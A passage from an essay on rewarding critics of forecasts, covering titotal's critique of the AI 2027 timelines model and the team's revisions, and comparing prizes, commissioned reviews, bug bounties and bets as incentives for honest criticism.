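titotal's other complaints included that many different curves fitted the same few data points, and that part of the code did not do what the write-up claimed. titotal also examined the team's argument that companies were now releasing models sooner after training them, which was supposed to support faster growth. If older models had waited longer for release, progress between them had really been slower than the release dates suggested, so any correction would probably point the other way. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

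The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, about six months after the critique. The team had fixed a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, which pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the improvements titotal and Johnson suggested, and a few of the team's own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

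Lifland hadn't expected such a large effect. When he first replied to titotal in June 2025, he wrote that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the team's overall median significantly, but he later added a note that they plausibly would.

But the team rejected the charge that the model was bad and kept the assumption its critics disliked most, that growth might accelerate. On reflection, they decided it deserved more than the 45% weight they had first given it. One reason was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

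The later date didn't last either. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for a related milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project reported a similar change for Lifland. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. The corrections are still just as valuable, because the old model contained mistakes whichever date proves right.

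### What each kind of payment rewards

Paying for a change of mind gives critics a reason to challenge a funder's central beliefs, but it can also reward rhetoric. Suppose Ben knows two good reasons to think the risk is lower than Beckstead's 15%, each of which would halve the odds, and one good reason to think it is higher, which would double them. If he presents only the first two, Beckstead's estimate falls to about 4% and Ben wins $500,000, even if every sentence in his essay is true. If he presents all three, the estimate falls to about 8%, which is above the 7% threshold, so he doesn't win the prize.

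A reader of Beckstead's announcement noticed this incentive and suggested paying for each shift in proportion to its size. That would help only if the fund measured each argument's effect separately. If it paid for the overall shift, Ben would still do better by leaving out his third reason. Another reader argued that small shifts aren't worth much. An argument that moves a funder a tenth of the way to a threshold changes perhaps a tenth as many decisions and improves each by about a tenth as much, so it is worth about 1% of the full amount.

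The superforecaster panel wouldn't have solved the problem. It could add prizes but not take them away, so it protected critics from stubborn judges without protecting the fund from a persuasive essay that was wrong. Michael Cohen, who later won one of Open Philanthropy's third prizes, posted a more promising idea under Open Philanthropy (2022). Anonymous reviewers would send their comments to the writer, who could answer them before the judges decided. A reviewer who knew Ben's third reason could then bring it up.

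Judging essays on their general quality weakens the incentive to be one-sided, since judges can give credit for an honest account of the other side. Open Philanthropy based a third of the marks on general quality. But quality is a matter of taste, and judges' reasons are much harder to check than whether an essay met a threshold. Beckstead's rules specified exactly what critics had to achieve, while Open Philanthropy's winners didn't learn which of their arguments had worked.

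A reviewer paid the same fee whatever they conclude has no financial reason to exaggerate, apart from wanting to be hired again. Commissioned reviews suit a long argument like Carlsmith's, where a reviewer may agree with five steps and reject the sixth. The main weakness is that the organisation chooses the reviewers and can disagree with them without consequence.

Errors are easier to judge because both sides can run the code and see who is right. But small faults are usually the easiest to prove. Suppose Ana can find ten bugs in ten hours and collect $100 for each. She could instead spend 100 hours arguing that the model rests on a mistaken idea, with a 20% chance that its authors will agree and pay her $250. She would earn $100 an hour for the bugs, but could expect only 50 cents an hour for the deeper criticism.

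The AI 2027 bounties partly fit this pattern, since the authors fixed the bugs but kept the idea of accelerating growth. But titotal, working in spare time, wrote a critique almost as long as the original write-up and attacked its foundations. For that much work, $500 is a token of thanks rather than payment. It probably mattered more that the team had published its code, checked the criticisms and answered them in detail. The $2,500 for an alternative scenario was also a sensible way to reward people who rejected the whole approach. titotal wrote one called "Slopworld" but did not present it as a forecast.

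The AI 2027 team also offered bets. Jan Kulveit will win $100 if the scenario proves less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, and will otherwise pay the team $800. The bet makes financial sense for Kulveit only if he is at least 89% sure of winning. Bets are much harder to win with rhetoric, but they need a question that resolves while both sides are around to pay. The team found that most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, so taking more of them would have tested little else.
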